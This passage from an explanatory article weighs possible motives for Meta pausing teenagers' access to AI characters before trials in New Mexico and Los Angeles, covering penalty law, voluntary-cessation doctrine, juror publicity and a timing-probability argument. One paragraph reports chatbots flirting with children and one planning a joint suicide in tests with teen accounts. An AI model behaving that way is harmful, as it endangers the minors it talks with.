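Civil penalties under the UPA are for past violations, so the pause could help Meta avoid new penalties but could not reduce those for anything it had already done. Continuing to offer the characters after the safety staff's warnings became public would also have made any later violations look more deliberate.

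### Stopping voluntarily and court orders

The state also wanted orders about Meta's future conduct. A defendant can argue that such orders are unnecessary because it has already stopped doing what they would forbid. Courts are suspicious of this argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again when the case is over.

In *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), the US Supreme Court considered what happens when a defendant stops the challenged conduct after being sued. The government had sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he then resigned from them. The court held that his resignations did not end the case. They did help him avoid a court order, though. The court upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue one because the government had not shown enough danger that he would do it again to make the refusal an abuse of discretion.

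Federal courts have placed a heavy burden on defendants who argue that a case is over because they changed their behavior. State courts make their own rules, but Meta would have had trouble meeting that standard in any court. It said the pause was temporary and that it planned to offer teenagers AI characters again. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, and the pause did not change the recommendations and age checks at the center of the state's case.

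GDN Online reported that the pause did not prevent a court order on Meta's chatbots in August. Meta's lawyers could have foreseen in January that a temporary measure was unlikely to satisfy the judge, so the hope of avoiding an order is a poor explanation for the timing.

### Publicity and jurors

Meta had more to gain from the pause outside the courtroom. Its *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* responds to the lawsuits by describing the protections the company has introduced for teenagers. The pause gave Meta another protection to cite when answering its critics.

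Judges tell jurors to ignore news about a case and decide it on the evidence. That instruction cannot erase opinions that people in Santa Fe and Los Angeles formed when they read about Meta in January, before they knew they would be jurors.

The news probably didn't improve anyone's opinion, though. MediaPost's story about the pause reminded readers that Meta had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, and that The Washington Post had found a chatbot planning a joint suicide in tests with teenagers' accounts. People who had never heard of AI characters would have learned about the worst reports and the pause at the same time.

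Safety announcements also carried a legal risk for Meta, because New Mexico was suing it over what it told the public about safety. In a letter released on 21 December 2025, Torrez accused the company of exaggerating how well its new movie-style ratings would protect teenagers, according to *New Mexico AG Torrez Demands Meta Halt 'False' PG-13 Claims*. A month later, Meta's update promised that the new characters would be "an even better experience" but did not say they would be safer, an omission its lawyers may have preferred.

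### Why the dates cannot show motive

The timing of the pause is evidence for an explanation only if that timing would have been less likely under the alternatives. That depends partly on how likely Meta's announcement was to fall close to a trial by chance.

Even if Meta's explanation is completely true and the trials had no influence, it had promised the controls for "early next year" and would have needed to make some announcement in roughly the first three months of 2026, a period of 90 days. On 73 of those days, from 12 January to 25 March, Meta was either within two weeks of jury selection in Los Angeles or had at least one of the two trials under way. If Meta had picked a day at random, there would have been about an 81 percent chance that reporters could connect it to a trial.

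The chance of a coincidence is lower if only the days just before a trial count. Jury selection in one city or the other was less than about two weeks away on 21 of the 90 days, or 23 percent. The timing is therefore a reason to take seriously the explanations that cite the trials, but a coincidence with that probability is not unusual.

Reporters could also have linked the pause to a recent event if Meta had announced it on many other dates. An announcement on 10 November would have come three days after the ruling on chatbot records, and one on 22 December the day after Torrez released his letter. Meta had so many legal problems that almost any change to a product for teenagers would have looked like a response to one of them.

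The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the trials did not influence the October promise. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* shows that the companies already knew in October that the first Los Angeles trial would begin in late January. Meta published its promise on 17 October, a week after telling the New Mexico court that chatbots were irrelevant to the case. If Meta chose "early next year" to have the controls ready for the trials, the product schedule and the trials both explain the January date.

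More than one explanation could be true. Engineers may have wanted to avoid doing the same work twice, while lawyers may have wanted the characters closed before a jury heard about them. It would help to know when someone at Meta first proposed closing teenagers' access and whether its trial lawyers took part in the decision, but neither fact is public. American law generally lets a company keep its requests for legal advice confidential, so if the trials did lead to the decision, the best evidence of that may never become public.
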